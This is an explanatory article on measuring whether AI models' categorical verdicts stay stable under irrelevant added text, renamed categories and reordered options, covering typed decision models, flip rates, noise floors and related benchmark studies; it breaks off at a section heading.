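# Robustness of AI models' categorical judgements under distraction and recategorisation

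## What a categorical judgement is and what should leave it unchanged

A categorical judgement is an answer that assigns an input to one of a stated set of categories. A spam filter makes one when it marks a message as spam, and a language model makes one when a user asks it whether a proof is correct or a request is safe. Software now acts on many such answers directly. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy et al., 2026) lists typical uses, including routing a support request, flagging a harmful message and checking whether a retrieved document supports a claim. A categorical judgement is useful only if it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers test this by adding irrelevant material to the input (distraction) or by keeping the input unchanged and changing the categories (recategorisation).

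### The parts of a judgement

Suppose a software company receives this message: "You charged my card twice for March. Please return one of the payments." A model has to send it to one of three teams. The company's prompt explains that billing handles payments, invoices and refunds, engineering handles faults in the product, and retention handles customers who are thinking of leaving. The model answers "billing".

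The message is the case. The words "billing", "engineering" and "retention" are the category names, and the explanations of what each team handles are the category definitions. Each name and its definition together make an option. The model may answer only with an option from the list, and the option it returns is the verdict.

In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a case s, an instruction q ("Which team should handle this message?") and k options, each with a name nᵢ and a definition dᵢ. It computes a score zᵢ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The verdict is the option with the highest probability.

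In ordinary use, a category's name and definition agree, which makes a correct answer hard to interpret. A model could send the message to billing because refunds fall under billing's definition, or because talk of charges and cards tends to occur near the word "billing", and we cannot tell which from accuracy on ordinary questions. Many real prompts also leave the definitions out, so only the name indicates what the category means. Replacing "billing" with "A" in such a prompt deletes information the model needed, so a renaming test is fair only where the prompt states the definitions.

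### Typed decision models and Jev

Some recent models, called typed decision models, take these parts as separate fields and return only a probability for each answer in a declared set. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), presented it in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* as the first "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three question types. A Choice picks one option from a list, a Score places the case on a rubric, and a Noul (short for Bernoulli) gives the probability that a statement is true. A Choice can have up to 255 options, each with an optional description.

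Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a similar request, in which a customer complains that payouts keep failing. The options are billing, technical, account and sales, each with a short description. Jev returned "billing" with probability 0.97.

TypeSafe AI advertises that Jev never makes a type error, meaning that it never returns an answer from outside the list. Sun and colleagues point out that this covers little. In the open models they studied, the software masks every score outside the list before it computes the probabilities, so the guarantee holds whatever the model has learned. A wrong answer from the list, such as sending a refund request to the engineers, still passes the type check.

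People also use "Jev" to describe a type of interface. Willison (2026), in *Release*, called OpenAI's new Decisions API "Jev-style" because it offers the same three question types, which OpenAI's *Decisions* describes as checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring against a rubric. Google followed in November with a decision model that handles more than text, which Choi and Yu (2026) announced in *Gemini Decisions API*. Some open models have similar names, such as Kev, NanoJev and LightJev.

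Models with the same interface can differ greatly in ability. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 25 model configurations on a benchmark of 36 datasets. Jev answered 78.4% of the choice and yes/no questions correctly and the largest Kev 77.2%, while Laya, a small open model that recurs in the robustness literature, answered 26.3% correctly. Models with nearly identical names can also be different models, as with the Open-Jev that Sun and colleagues tested and the OpenJev that Duan and colleagues tested. A finding about "a Jev-like model" therefore means little unless the reader knows which model was tested.

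The problem extends beyond this product class. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) observes that an ordinary language model does the same job when a program scores a fixed set of answer strings and picks the one with the highest score. Deußer and colleagues did this with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They gave each option a one-token code, read the model's next-token probabilities, and kept only those for the codes.

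### Distraction and recategorisation

Suppose the customer adds, "My sister, who is an engineer, noticed it while we were packing for a holiday." The verdict should remain "billing", because the new sentence doesn't affect which team should act. This requirement is called invariance. The added sentence is a distractor, and a fairly difficult one, because "engineer" resembles the name of another category and could mislead a model that matches words.

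Whether an addition is irrelevant depends on how the categories are defined. If the customer had written that the payments page froze, the added sentence would describe a fault in the product, and there would be a reason to send the message to engineering. A test author has to check every addition against the category definitions, or the test will penalise models for responding to relevant information.

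Under recategorisation, the message stays identical but the company changes its categories. In the mildest version, it replaces the three names with A, B and C and keeps the definitions. The right verdict is now "A", which is a new label for the same decision.

Swapping two names is more revealing. Suppose the prompt now defines "engineering" as the team that handles payments, invoices and refunds, and "billing" as the team that handles product faults. The correct answer for the refund request becomes "engineering". A model that still answers "billing" has changed its decision, because it now sends the customer to the team that handles product faults. Comparing only the printed names would count this model as fully stable, so Sun and colleagues record which definition a model selects and disregard the name.

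What recategorisation demands is a matched change: the answer should change in exactly the way the new categories dictate, and in no other way. Papers often call this equivariance. Write f(s, O) for the verdict on case s with options O, and T for the change to the categories. The two requirements are then

- invariance: f(s with a distractor, O) = f(s, O)
- matched change: f(s, T(O)) = T(f(s, O))

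The second line means that changing the categories and then asking should give the same result as asking first and translating the old answer. For the swap, T exchanges "billing" and "engineering". If the company merges billing and retention into one team called "accounts", T sends both old names to "accounts". Splits are harder. If billing becomes "invoices" and "refunds", an old answer of "billing" leaves two candidates, and choosing the right one requires the new definitions.

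One could object that the swap is unfair, because a human clerk who read that "billing" repairs software might suspect a mistake in the form and ask about it. Sun and colleagues reply that a cat named "Dog" is still a cat, and their prompts do state the new pairing in full. Both points seem right. A model confined to a list of options cannot ask, so its verdict after a swap shows whether it follows the name or the definition when the two conflict. This is weaker evidence about whether the model can apply a definition at all. Names with no meaning of their own, such as random strings, are a better way to test that ability by itself because they do not conflict with the definition.

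### Edits that should change the answer

A program that ignores its input and prints "billing" for every message would pass any test that only checks whether distractions change the answer. A sound test therefore also needs edits that change the case enough to make a different answer correct. Suppose the customer instead writes, "You charged my card correctly for March. Please close my account when the month ends." The message still mentions a card and a charge, but it now belongs with retention, and a model that still answers "billing" is rigid rather than robust.

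The same output can thus be right or wrong depending on what the tester changed.

| Edit to the original request | Right verdict | What a repeated "billing" means |
|---|---|---|
| Add the sentence about the sister | billing | The decision held |
| Swap the names "billing" and "engineering" | engineering | The model followed the name |
| Replace the refund request with a cancellation | retention | The model is rigid |

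*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) is a test suite built around this distinction. It makes 17 kinds of small edits to existing test items, from misspellings to changes in dialect. Misspelling "everyone loves dogs" as "evryone loves dogs" preserves its sentiment, while changing it to "no one loves dogs" reverses it. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and the researchers discarded any that altered more of the text than intended. For the four classification tasks, human annotators then checked that each edited text was fluent and contained the intended change. In a second round, annotators labelled the edited text without seeing the original label. If their label differed from the original, a model had to change its answer to count as correct.

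FLUKE's "unrobustness" score is the average of |mᵢ − oᵢ|, as a percentage, where oᵢ is 1 if the model gets original item i right and 0 if not, and mᵢ is the same for the edited version. The difference is 0 when the model is right both times, even if the edit required a new answer. It is 1 when a rigid model gets the original right but keeps the same answer after an edit that required a new one. It is also 1 when the model goes from wrong to right, on the reasoning that an answer that depends on phrasing is brittle in either direction. Because the difference is also 0 when the model is wrong both times, the score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

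Negation gave the models the most trouble on school mathematics problems, where several of the negations change a premise and therefore the answer. Correctness changed on 18% of items for Llama 3.1 405B, 15% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, 9% for DeepSeek R1 and 7% for GPT-5. Misspellings changed correctness by no more than 2% for any of the five. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute the negation result to memorisation, with the models answering as though the familiar premise still held. Larger size gave limited protection. The rate was 22% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 17% for the 70-billion version and 18% for the largest.

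These results are for arithmetic. The closest task in the suite to a categorical judgement asks which of two people a pronoun refers to. On that task, negation changed correctness on 21% to 31% of items across all eight models tested, which included the older BERT, GPT-2 and T5. That figure is harder to interpret because only some negations change who the pronoun refers to, and the pooled score does not separate models that missed a real change from models that reacted to an immaterial one. With about 100 items per edit, small differences between models are also weak evidence. All eight models predate the 2026 generation, so the percentages matter less here than the test's design, which penalises ignoring the input as much as overreacting to it.

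### Borderline cases

Every message so far has had one right destination, but many real messages fit more than one. For example, "You charged my card twice for March, and if it happens again I will take my business elsewhere" could go to billing or retention. The failed-payout ticket that Jev assigned to billing with probability 0.97 also fits two options, because the customer quoted an error code and the definition of the "technical" option covered error messages. A high probability therefore doesn't prove that the definitions allowed only one answer.

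Psychologists have long known that things belong to everyday categories to different degrees, and that people who sort the doubtful cases twice sometimes change their answers. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) assembled three classic sets of human ratings, two by Eleanor Rosch from the 1970s and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg from 1978. People rate a robin as a typical bird, and an orange as a better example of a fruit than a squash. A dress is much more clearly clothing than a sticking plaster, which is a doubtful case.

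Categories also nest. *The effects of sensorimotor and linguistic information on the basic-level advantage* (van Hoef, Connell and Lynott, 2023) gives the example of a small brown creature that is a house sparrow, a sparrow, a bird and an animal. A list that offered both "billing" and "complaints" would have the same defect, because it would contain two correct answers at different levels of generality.

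Language models seem to match human categories more closely than they match human judgements of how typical each member is. Shani and colleagues compared human typicality ratings with the internal word representations of more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Groupings built from those representations matched human categories well above chance, but for most models the correlation with the typicality ratings stayed below 0.2. The study measured representations rather than verdicts, and it could not include closed models such as GPT-5. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the cases that are borderline for people are also borderline for models.

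The verdict is whichever option has the highest probability, so a small shift in probability can change it and a large shift can leave it the same. For example, the verdict changes if a model moves from 51% billing and 49% retention to the reverse, but not if billing drops from 97% to 60%. The number of changed verdicts in a stability test therefore depends heavily on how many close cases the test contains. This is one reason to compare the flip rate (the share of cases whose answer changes between two versions of a question) with a noise floor (the change that appears when one asks the identical question again).

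FLUKE removes doubtful items by rejecting any that annotators marked "Neutral" or "Not sure". The remaining items have a defensible right answer, but the results then describe only clear cases, and a company's inbox also contains doubtful ones. The alternative is to write the boundary into the definitions, for instance by adding that retention takes any message that mentions leaving, whatever else it concerns. The message from the customer who threatens to go elsewhere then belongs in retention, and a model that picks billing has failed to apply a rule it was given.

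## How stability is measured

Comparing accuracy before and after a change can miss instability, because accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a tester has ten questions, each with two possible answers. The tester asks a model each question ten times as written and ten times with an irrelevant paragraph in front. The invented results below show how often the model was right.

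| Question | Right out of 10, as written | Right out of 10, with the paragraph | Change in share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | +0.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | +0.7 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | +0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is right 60% of the time in both columns, so the change in accuracy is zero. However, the paragraph moved the model from mostly right to mostly wrong on questions 5 and 6, and from mostly wrong to mostly right on questions 7 and 8. These losses and gains cancel in the average.

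If we take the model's more frequent answer to each question as its verdict, the flip rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. In symbols,

F = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[vᵢ ≠ vᵢ′]

where vᵢ and vᵢ′ are the verdicts on question i in the two versions, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. Correct answers don't appear in the formula, so a company can compute a flip rate on its own unlabelled messages. With three or more options, a model can also flip without any change in correctness, for instance by moving a refund request from one wrong team to another.

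The share of questions right in every version is also 40% here (questions 1 to 4). This share is a better guide than the 60% accuracy for someone who can't control what else ends up in the input. Adding versions can lower it but never raise it, so it is comparable only between tests with the same number of versions.

### Instability and Worst-tail Degradation

Flip rates treat a slide from 9 right answers to 1 the same as a slide from 6 to 4. Two finer measures come from Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, a study that put meaningless pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions. Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of right answers to question i, averaged over all the irrelevant texts the tester tried. Instability is the mean absolute change per question:

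Instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

In the table, this is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.30. The share of right answers to each question went up or down by an average of 30 percentage points, although overall accuracy didn't change.

Worst-tail Degradation is the mean loss among the worst-hit K per cent of questions. Sort the changes from most negative to most positive, and let m be K per cent of N, rounded up. Then

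Worst-tail Degradation = −(1/m) × (sum of the m lowest Δᵢ)

With K = 10, the worst tenth of the table is question 6 alone, so Worst-tail Degradation is 0.80. With K = 20, it is the average for questions 6 and 5, or 0.70. Worst-tail Degradation measures only losses, while Instability also counts gains.

Both measures have limitations. Δᵢ is already an average over texts, so it can be zero for a question that one text makes easier and another makes harder. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model with accuracy near zero has little room to change, so a low Instability should be interpreted alongside the model's accuracy.

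### The noise floor

Instability and Worst-tail Degradation would both be above zero even if the paragraph had no effect, because a model's score varies by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its scores on two sets of ten tries will differ by 0.18 on average. At a 90% chance, the average difference is still 0.10. These differences cancel in a plain average, but Instability takes absolute values, so they add up. Worst-tail Degradation is affected even more, because it selects the questions with the largest losses, and some of those losses are due to chance. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same inflation in tests of prompt wording, where two prompts with identical answer probabilities will still produce different samples if each is called only a few times.

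Zhang and colleagues estimate the size of this effect by drawing answers at random from the runs without irrelevant text, labelling one batch "before" and another "after", and computing both measures on the fake comparison. They average the results over 1,000 such comparisons to get the noise floor, which they subtract from the observed values. For the invented table, the floor is about 0.06 for Instability and 0.19 for Worst-tail Degradation at K = 10, which leaves 0.24 and 0.61. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the observed Worst-tail Degradation was 20.6% and the floor was 10.6%, so about half of the apparent degradation was due to chance.

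Subtracting the whole floor tends to overcorrect, because chance inflates an absolute change less when the true change is large. An alternative is to split the runs into two halves, select the worst-hit questions using one half and measure their losses on the other. A question that did badly only by chance in the first half will usually recover in the second. This method gave a higher figure than subtraction in 31 of the 32 model-benchmark combinations in the study, for example 12.0% rather than 10.0% for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro.

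The simplest floor for a flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the identical question is asked again. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes that language models can vary between identical requests even when the software always takes the most probable next word. Jev also varies a little. When Sun and colleagues ran 300 questions through it twice, at most 1.33% of verdicts changed. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early research, cites another test in which 4 of 510 changed.

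*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) shows how to use such a floor. Jev compared pairs of statements from political science studies, and on 493 repeated requests it chose the same winner 98.6% of the time, which puts the floor at 1.4%. Reversing the order changed 8.8% of the winners in one study and 8.5% in another, about six times the floor. Jev leaned slightly towards the second statement in the first study. It had almost no net lean in the second study, because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out, like the gains and losses in the table.

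A model's answers may vary more when an altered question is repeated than when the original is. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which varies the setup of a language model that judges other models' answers, therefore reports how much the judgements change beyond the disagreement found when each setup is repeated.

Researchers can also easily compare a noise floor with the wrong quantity. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had three models call software tools on 150 tasks, ten times each, at the least random setting. At least one run disagreed with the others on 0.7% of tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Four harmless variations in the prompt moved average accuracy by about two points at most but changed which tasks succeeded.

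Chen and colleagues report that rewording produces 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. That ratio divides the spread of single-task results by the spread of whole-test averages, which naturally vary much less. Task by task, their figures imply that two wordings disagree on roughly 3% to 4% of Gemini's results, compared with about 1% for two identical runs. For Llama 3.3 70B, both rates are about 1%. Rewording still matters for two of the three models, but much less than the ratio suggests.

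Repeating questions does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. If 8 of 100 questions flip, another equally good set of 100 might easily give 5 or 11. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to one fixed question. Averaging repeated answers reduces prediction noise, while using more questions or comparing results on the same questions reduces data noise. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if one ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Stability tests already have the benefit of paired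 comparison, since they compare each question with an altered version of itself.

### Neutral controls

Repeating an identical question measures randomness but not the side effects of editing the prompt. When a tester swaps the names of two categories, the definitions also change places in the prompt, and that alone may affect a model's verdict. Sun and colleagues therefore perform the same swap with neutral names, such as 0 and 1. On Laya, swapping "yes" and "no" flipped 76.9% of verdicts, compared with 6.5% for 0 and 1. The ordinary meaning of the names can account for the difference of 70.4 points.

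### Lost and reversed rankings

A high flip rate can mean that the model can no longer tell the cases apart, that its cut-off has shifted, or that it now ranks the cases in reverse. AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, helps distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model scores two fraudulent invoices at 0.45 and 0.40, and two honest ones at 0.20 and 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.5 it catches no fraud, but its AUC is 1, and lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would catch both fraudulent invoices without flagging the honest ones. If the scores were no longer related to fraud, the AUC would be near 0.5. If the honest invoices scored 0.8 and 0.9 and the fraudulent ones 0.1 and 0.2, the AUC would be 0, and no cut-off would help because the model would be separating the two kinds but labelling them backwards.

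After the yes/no swap, Laya's AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.232, which means its ranking largely reversed. Swapping "negative" and "positive" flipped 48% of its verdicts but lowered the AUC only from 0.826 to 0.758. The second swap left most of the ranking intact, so the flip rate alone would overstate the damage.

### Distance between probabilities

Where a model returns probabilities, a tester can compare the whole distribution as well as the winner. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, uses the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q over the same answers:

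TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Suppose a model gives billing, engineering and retention probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, then 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14 when the options are reordered. The distance is ½ × (0.08 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.08, meaning that 8% of the probability has moved to different answers. The verdict is still billing, but the model fails Feng's test because the distance is above the limit of 0.05.

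The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Reversing a 51–49 split changes the verdict, but the distance is only 0.02. Flip rates are the natural choice when software acts on the top answer, while distances matter more when it acts on a threshold, for example by sending every case below 65% to a person.

### A model that always picks the first option

A model that compares two answers and always chooses the first will score 50% if the better answer comes first in half of the questions. Reversing every pair leaves its accuracy at 50%, but it now gets the other half of the questions right. It gets no question right in both orders, and its flip rate is 100% because reversing a pair always changes which answer it picks.

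The share of questions answered correctly in both orders distinguishes this model from others with the same accuracy. A model that picks at random between two answers each time is right 50% of the time in each order, but right in both orders on only about 25% of the questions. A model that gives the same answer in either order, and is right on half of the questions, is right in both orders on 50%.

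Real models show a weaker form of this habit of choosing by position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which language models chose between human and machine-written texts. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items in each run, with a median of 40%. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the four options of legal exam questions without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first only 8%. Its accuracy was 12% when the right option came first and 65% when it came last, while GPT-5.6 scored close to 50% wherever the right option was placed. If a test uses only one fixed order, a preference for a position could therefore look like knowledge.

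Averaging the two orders removes the habit's effect on the score, but it also hides that the verdict reversed. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) instead reports the reversed pairs separately, as comparisons the judge can't resolve.

### Difficulty and prompt sensitivity

Most benchmarks have questions of unequal difficulty, so scores vary a great deal even if wording has no effect. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, divide the variation into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

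Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term, difficulty, is how much the questions differ in their average score across versions. The second, prompt sensitivity, is how much the score on the same question varies between versions. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

In the ten-question table, the verdicts average 1 across the two versions for four questions, ½ for four and 0 for two. Difficulty is 0.14 and prompt sensitivity is 0.10, so brittleness is 0.10 / 0.24, or 42%.

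Romanou and colleagues edited six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, personas, paraphrases and other changes. Prompt sensitivity accounted for about half of the variance for most of the six open-weight Llama and Qwen models, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A single edit changed the ranking of the open-weight models in 63% of cases. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy but barely reduced its sensitivity to edits. Under the most damaging word-level edits, its accuracy fell by 2.38 points with step-by-step reasoning and 2.79 without.

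Because the denominator of the brittleness score includes variation in question difficulty, the same number of flips gives a higher score on a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard for the model. If the model in the table had been right on questions 9 and 10 in both versions, its four flips would have given a brittleness of 62.5% instead of 42%. Romanou and colleagues offer a related explanation for why prompt sensitivity exceeded half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, two exam-style benchmarks. They suggest that many models have reached similar competence on these benchmarks, so wording becomes the main factor in whether an answer is right.

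Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so random variation between runs counts as prompt sensitivity. A model that guessed at random on ten versions of every question would have an expected brittleness of 90%, even though the wording had no effect on its answers. They therefore treat their prompt share as an upper bound. Randomness is probably a small part of the result for Claude, which they ran at temperature zero, but they did no repeat runs to measure it.

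Finally, some of the edits are large. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. A language model rated 99.8% of sampled word-level edits as leaving the question answerable, but people also make more mistakes when half the words are misspelled. If an edit damages the question enough, even a good model's accuracy should fall.

### When accuracy should fall

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, use this expectation to test whether a model makes too little use of its input. They corrupt the input more and more heavily, and treat it as a warning sign if the model's performance doesn't get worse. The coherence score in JevBench doesn't catch this problem, since a reference model that ignores the input and gives every option equal probability scores 89.4, higher than any of the 21 real models.

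Researchers gave GPT-5-mini 20 labelled examples of a task and asked it to label new cases at increasing levels of corruption, with five repetitions at each level. They corrupted text by removing words, swapping letters and adding typos, and tables of data by adding random noise to the numbers. They then fitted a straight line, score = β₀ + β₁ × corruption, and tested whether the slope β₁ was significantly below zero.

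Accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets, where the task was to identify the sentiment of film reviews, business reviews and financial news. On tabular data, accuracy fell in only 49 of 138 classification tasks, and the score fell in 5 of 21 tasks that involved predicting a number. GPT-5-mini may often have answered the tabular questions from memorised associations or other shortcuts, making little use of the figures it was given.

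The tabular result also has more ordinary explanations. A model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. Khomiakov and Frellsen found lower median accuracy on clean data for the tasks that showed no decline (61.8% against 69.1%), but the confidence interval for the difference, −3.6 to +18.6 points, includes zero. The noise also left non-numeric columns unchanged, so the model could have relied on those legitimately. And a decline may be real even if its slope is not statistically significant over five repetitions. All of the main results come from one model, so the contrast between text and tables may not hold for others.

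A missing decline is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model ignores its input. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* tests this more directly by replacing the input with an empty one in one condition and with the text of a different case in another. If most verdicts stay the same under both replacements, the model is answering from the question and its options alone.

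## Irrelevant text and suggested answers

Added text can change a verdict for different reasons, depending on what it contains. The table shows four additions to the double-charge message, whose correct category is billing.

| Text added to the message | What it carries | What a changed verdict indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words such as "grfogdm qzdk" | Nothing | Extra text disturbs the model even without any meaning |
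| A web page about crowdfunding | Unrelated meaning | The model fails to set other subject matter aside |
| "My sister, who is an engineer, noticed it" | Overlap with the case or the categories | The model matches words and loses track of the facts |
| "An expert says this belongs to engineering" | A suggested answer | The model defers to the suggestion, perhaps rightly |

The first three give no reason to send the message anywhere else. The fourth might, if the expert exists and is usually right.

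### Overlap with the question

Early studies focused on how closely the irrelevant text was related to the question. Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, told BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 that Sebastian lives in France and asked for the capital of his country. All of the models preferred Paris to other capitals, but much less often when the text also mentioned Indonesia. Unrelated facts, such as that Sebastian drives a car, reduced accuracy only slightly. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. With step-by-step prompting, OpenAI's Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72% of the altered versions. Each problem had about 40 versions, and Codex solved every version for only 6% of the problems, though this was a demanding standard. Its accuracy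 was 63% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 81% when it was on another topic. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72% to 78%.

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models were still sensitive to irrelevant material in arithmetic problems. They reported that training on problems with strong distractors helped.

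Many small models now stay accurate when simple distractors are added. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave sixteen open-weight models four linked rules of the form "If X then Y" and a starting fact, and asked whether the conclusion was True, False or Indeterminate. They then mixed in up to 128 unrelated rules. Nine models never fell below 95% accuracy, including the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. Five more fell below 95% only at 128 unrelated rules. Llama 3.1 8B fell below it at 32, and DeepSeek-R1 14B dropped to 65% at 64. Each figure comes from 20 questions, so two errors put a model below 95%.

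This stability may partly reflect a habit of answering "True", which was always the right answer in the distraction test. In a separate test, Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain of rules and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven instruction-tuned models, which answer without long reasoning, almost never gave that answer and usually gave "True" instead. The nine reasoning models gave "Indeterminate" between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time.

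"True" is a defensible answer here because the prompt gave no instructions for conflicting premises, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every conclusion. Still, the two tests together do not show how much of the input the instruction-tuned models were using.

The improvement since 2023 is also uneven across models. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), GPT-4o-mini lost more than a fifth of its accuracy at the mildest level of interfering context, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not lose that much at any level.

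### Text with no meaning

All of these studies report accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for such changes using meaningless text. They generated a vocabulary of random strings of three to eight letters, removed any that are common in English, and combined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. They placed each context before the question as a separate message.

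Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, each question 20 times without a context and twice with each of the ten contexts. Reasoning was off, or at its lowest setting in models that don't allow it to be turned off. MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are multiple-choice, so the answers are categorical judgements. Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA have open-ended answers, so they show only whether the effect extends beyond fixed categories.

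The table gives the results for three of the models. Changes are in percentage points, and Instability and Worst-tail Degradation are reported after subtracting the noise floor.

| Model | Benchmark | Format | Accuracy without context (%) | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA | Multiple-choice | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
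| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | Open-ended | 12.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | SimpleQA | Open-ended | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA | Multiple-choice | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Humanity's Last Exam | Open-ended | 5.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | SimpleQA | Open-ended | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
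| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | Multiple-choice | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Humanity's Last Exam | Open-ended | 6.5 | +0.7 | 3.1 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | SimpleQA | Open-ended | 34.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |

Mistral Large 3's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 3.6 points overall, but by an average of 47 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 8.5 points higher on GPQA when 10,000 tokens of nonsense preceded the question. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning, and its average accuracy never changed by as much as one point.

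Results on most questions hardly changed. The most improved tenth of questions and the most degraded tenth together account for 88.3% of the total absolute change. Chance exaggerates this concentration somewhat, but Mistral's losses are too large for chance to explain. With separate runs for selecting and measuring the worst MMLU-Pro questions, Mistral's degradation on them was 51.8% (95% confidence interval 40.6% to 62.4%). The interval for GPT-5.5 was 5.8% to 18.4%.

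GPT-5.4's answers to a question on the value of 22 / 2 + 9 give some idea of what goes wrong. The right option is "H. 20". Without the pseudo-words, GPT-5.4 started with "A. 19", did the working and changed its answer to H. With the pseudo-words, it started with the same wrong option and then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. GPT-5.5 classified the errors on questions where accuracy had changed by more than 20 points, and it labelled 62% of the newly introduced errors on MMLU-Pro as calculation mistakes. The prompt was for an answer "along with a brief explanation", so a model could choose an option before doing the working, which may explain some of the instability.

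### Which questions change

Different models changed their answers on different questions. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, two models had about 8 of their 50 most degraded questions in common, compared with 5 expected by chance. The changes within each model were repeatable enough that, even with measurement noise, a true correlation of 0.30 would have shown up as at least 0.22. A company therefore can't find the messages that will confuse one model by testing another, but it can use two models that fail on different questions to check each other.

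This independence may not extend to other kinds of instability. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) examined answers about supplied documents in ten frontier configurations. On average, 19% of one configuration's five least stable items were among another's ten least stable, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Shared difficulty explained part of this overlap, but the overlap was still 5.6 times the chance level among items of similar difficulty. Unlike pseudo-words, documents may contain passages that are hard for every model and that models misread in the same way.

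Zhang and colleagues also looked for properties of the questions that might predict the change. Ambiguous wording, as rated by three language models, was unrelated to its size or direction. The model's own uncertainty was a weak predictor of size. Questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time tended to change more, with a correlation of 0.21 when the two measurements came from separate runs. Because of noise, even a perfect relation would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. Uncertainty did not predict whether the pseudo-words would help or hurt, so it can be used to find questions that need a second look, but not to decide which way to correct them.

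### Type and length of context

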